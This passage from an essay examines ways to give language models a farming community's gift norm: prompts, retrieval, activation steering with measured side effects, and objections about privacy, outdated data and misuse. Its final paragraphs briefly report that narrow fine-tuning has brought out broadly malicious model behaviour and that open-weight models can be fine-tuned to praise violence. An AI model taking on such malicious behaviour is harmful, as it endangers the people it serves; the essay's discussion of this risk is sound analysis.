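The choice of model affects how much control such a licence gives. To fine-tune a closed model, the community has to send its answers to the developer and rely on a contract. With an open-weight model, it can keep both the answers and the adapter on its own computer. Once the community publishes the adapter, it can't recall every copy, though it can still forbid certain uses.

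### Methods that need no training

Describing the norm in the prompt is the cheapest method. A one-page description is perhaps 700 tokens, works with closed models and is easy to correct. The 80 PALMS answers come to roughly 30,000 tokens, which was too long for a GPT-3 prompt but fits easily in the prompts of many current models. The community should therefore try a prompt before paying anyone to fine-tune a model.

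Prompts do not always overcome a model's defaults. Naming a country in the prompt often brings a model's answers closer to those of the country's people, but not reliably. Before Sri Lanka's local elections in 2025, the Collective Intelligence Project and local groups tested models on practical questions about voting. Most models gave generic, irrelevant answers, often even when the prompt supplied local context. These tests covered facts rather than values, but a model could similarly read a page about gifts and still give generic advice about the cousin.

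A prompt also helps only where somebody includes it. The community can build it into its own app, but a city doctor who uses an ordinary assistant won't know it exists. An adapter won't help the doctor either unless the assistant loads it.

If the community has more text than fits comfortably into a prompt, it can use retrieval. A program splits the documents into short passages, finds those most similar to the user's question and adds them to the prompt. Members can correct or delete a document without retraining anything, and the user can see which passages influenced the answer.

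Retrieval fails if the program finds the wrong passages. A question about a hospital bill shares few words with a story about seed, so the program might return a page about clinics instead. The community could reduce this risk by including its general rule in every prompt and using retrieval only to find similar cases. With a closed model, the retrieved passages still go to the developer's servers.

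Steering changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026), in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, had a language model draft dilemmas with two options each, such as whether to support a company's plan to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and selected 600 of them by hand. They used half of the dilemmas to find the average difference *v* between a model's activity for one kind of option and for the other. For the test, they changed the activity *h* at selected layers to

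*h*′ = *h* + α*v*,

where α sets the strength and direction of the push. This leaves the parameters unchanged, but somebody needs access to the model's internals to do it, which rules out most closed models.

The researchers tried to move three small models towards the average values of Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. Steering combined with a detailed prompt brought the models closer on average than either method alone. But moving a model along one axis of the Inglehart–Welzel map also moved it along the other. They measured this side effect by

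*E* = |unintended movement| / |intended movement|,

and found averages from 0.72 to 0.81 with steering alone. Moving a model one unit towards traditional values, for example, would also move it about three-quarters of a unit on the axis between survival and self-expression. Adding a prompt reduced *E* to between 0.53 and 0.74.

The researchers note that the two axes are also correlated across countries, at 0.47. If both axes had the same spread, a country one unit higher on one would on average be about half a unit higher on the other. The models therefore seem to link the two more strongly than people do. Even a model that matched the pattern across countries perfectly would be a problem for a community with an unusual combination of these values.

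General ability also declined. Gemma's score on a knowledge test fell from 60.8% to 53.0% with one combination of prompting and steering, though the detailed prompt alone lowered it to 56.2%. The other two models' scores fell less.

Steering is a poor fit for the farming community's norm. The members want a model to distinguish a gift between households from a purchase, not to oppose repayment in general, since a farmer who buys seed from a shop still has to pay for it. A single push towards "tradition" or "generosity" can't express that distinction, but a written rule can.

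### Objections and replies

A dataset about a community can harm its members. A lender might read that families never repay gifts and refuse to lend to them, although the norm does not apply to loans. A true story about a hospital bill could reveal a cousin's illness, even if the person telling it had agreed to publication. The community can avoid much of this by inventing the people in its answers, since it needs to teach a rule and not a family's history. It could also keep the answers private and share only the adapter, but fine-tuned models sometimes repeat their training text.

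Small datasets make it easier to remove an answer if a member changes their mind. The community can delete the answer and train a new adapter for less than a dollar, whereas a developer is unlikely to repeat a multimillion-dollar pretraining run for one person. Copies of the old adapter may remain in use, though, so the community still has to agree on the terms before anyone shares it.

Another objection is that a dataset records a culture at only one point in time. The latest wave of the World Values Survey ended in 2022, and customs may change quickly when young people leave a village for the city. Dang and colleagues caution that treating country averages as the truth turns a partial view into the standard. A model could also slow change by repeating the elders' version of a norm to people who are already revising it.

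Low costs also let the community put a date on its answers and rewrite them every few years. But if the volunteers who do this work lose interest, the adapter will keep giving old advice. A page in a prompt is easier to keep up to date, and any member can read it and see what is wrong.

Members may also disagree about what the answers should recommend, even after a company hands control to the community. The elders who write the answers may ignore newcomers much as the company ignored the elders. The score that Huang and colleagues used could help if the community has two main opinion groups. If everyone in one group would forbid any return gift and everyone in the other would allow a small one, either rule would score zero. An answer that explains both customs would score 0.81 if 90% of each group accepted it. Smaller minorities would still need a way to object, and members should be able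 to use the original model if they prefer it.

The same tools can also serve harmful values. Solaiman and Dennison thought PALMS could support nearly any position, and a group that wants a model to praise violence can rent the same kind of GPU as the farmers. Developers can refuse such training data for closed models, but they can't stop somebody from fine-tuning an open-weight model. Keeping the method from communities would do little to prevent misuse, because the techniques are already public.

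A developer could fix certain limits for everyone, such as a refusal to help with violence, and let communities change the rest. The farming community would still control most of the model's advice, but somebody would have to decide where the limits lie. Some communities would see the 2021 position on herbal medicine as interference, while many doctors would see it as a necessary protection. The argument for local control isn't enough to settle such a case, because the answer depends on how much harm the advice would do and to whom.

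Cheap fine-tuning may currently help people with harmful aims more than it helps the farmers. Malice and prejudice are common in pretraining text, and fine-tuning on narrow tasks has already brought out broadly malicious behaviour. A community with an unusual form of generosity may have to supply much more of that pattern in its own data.
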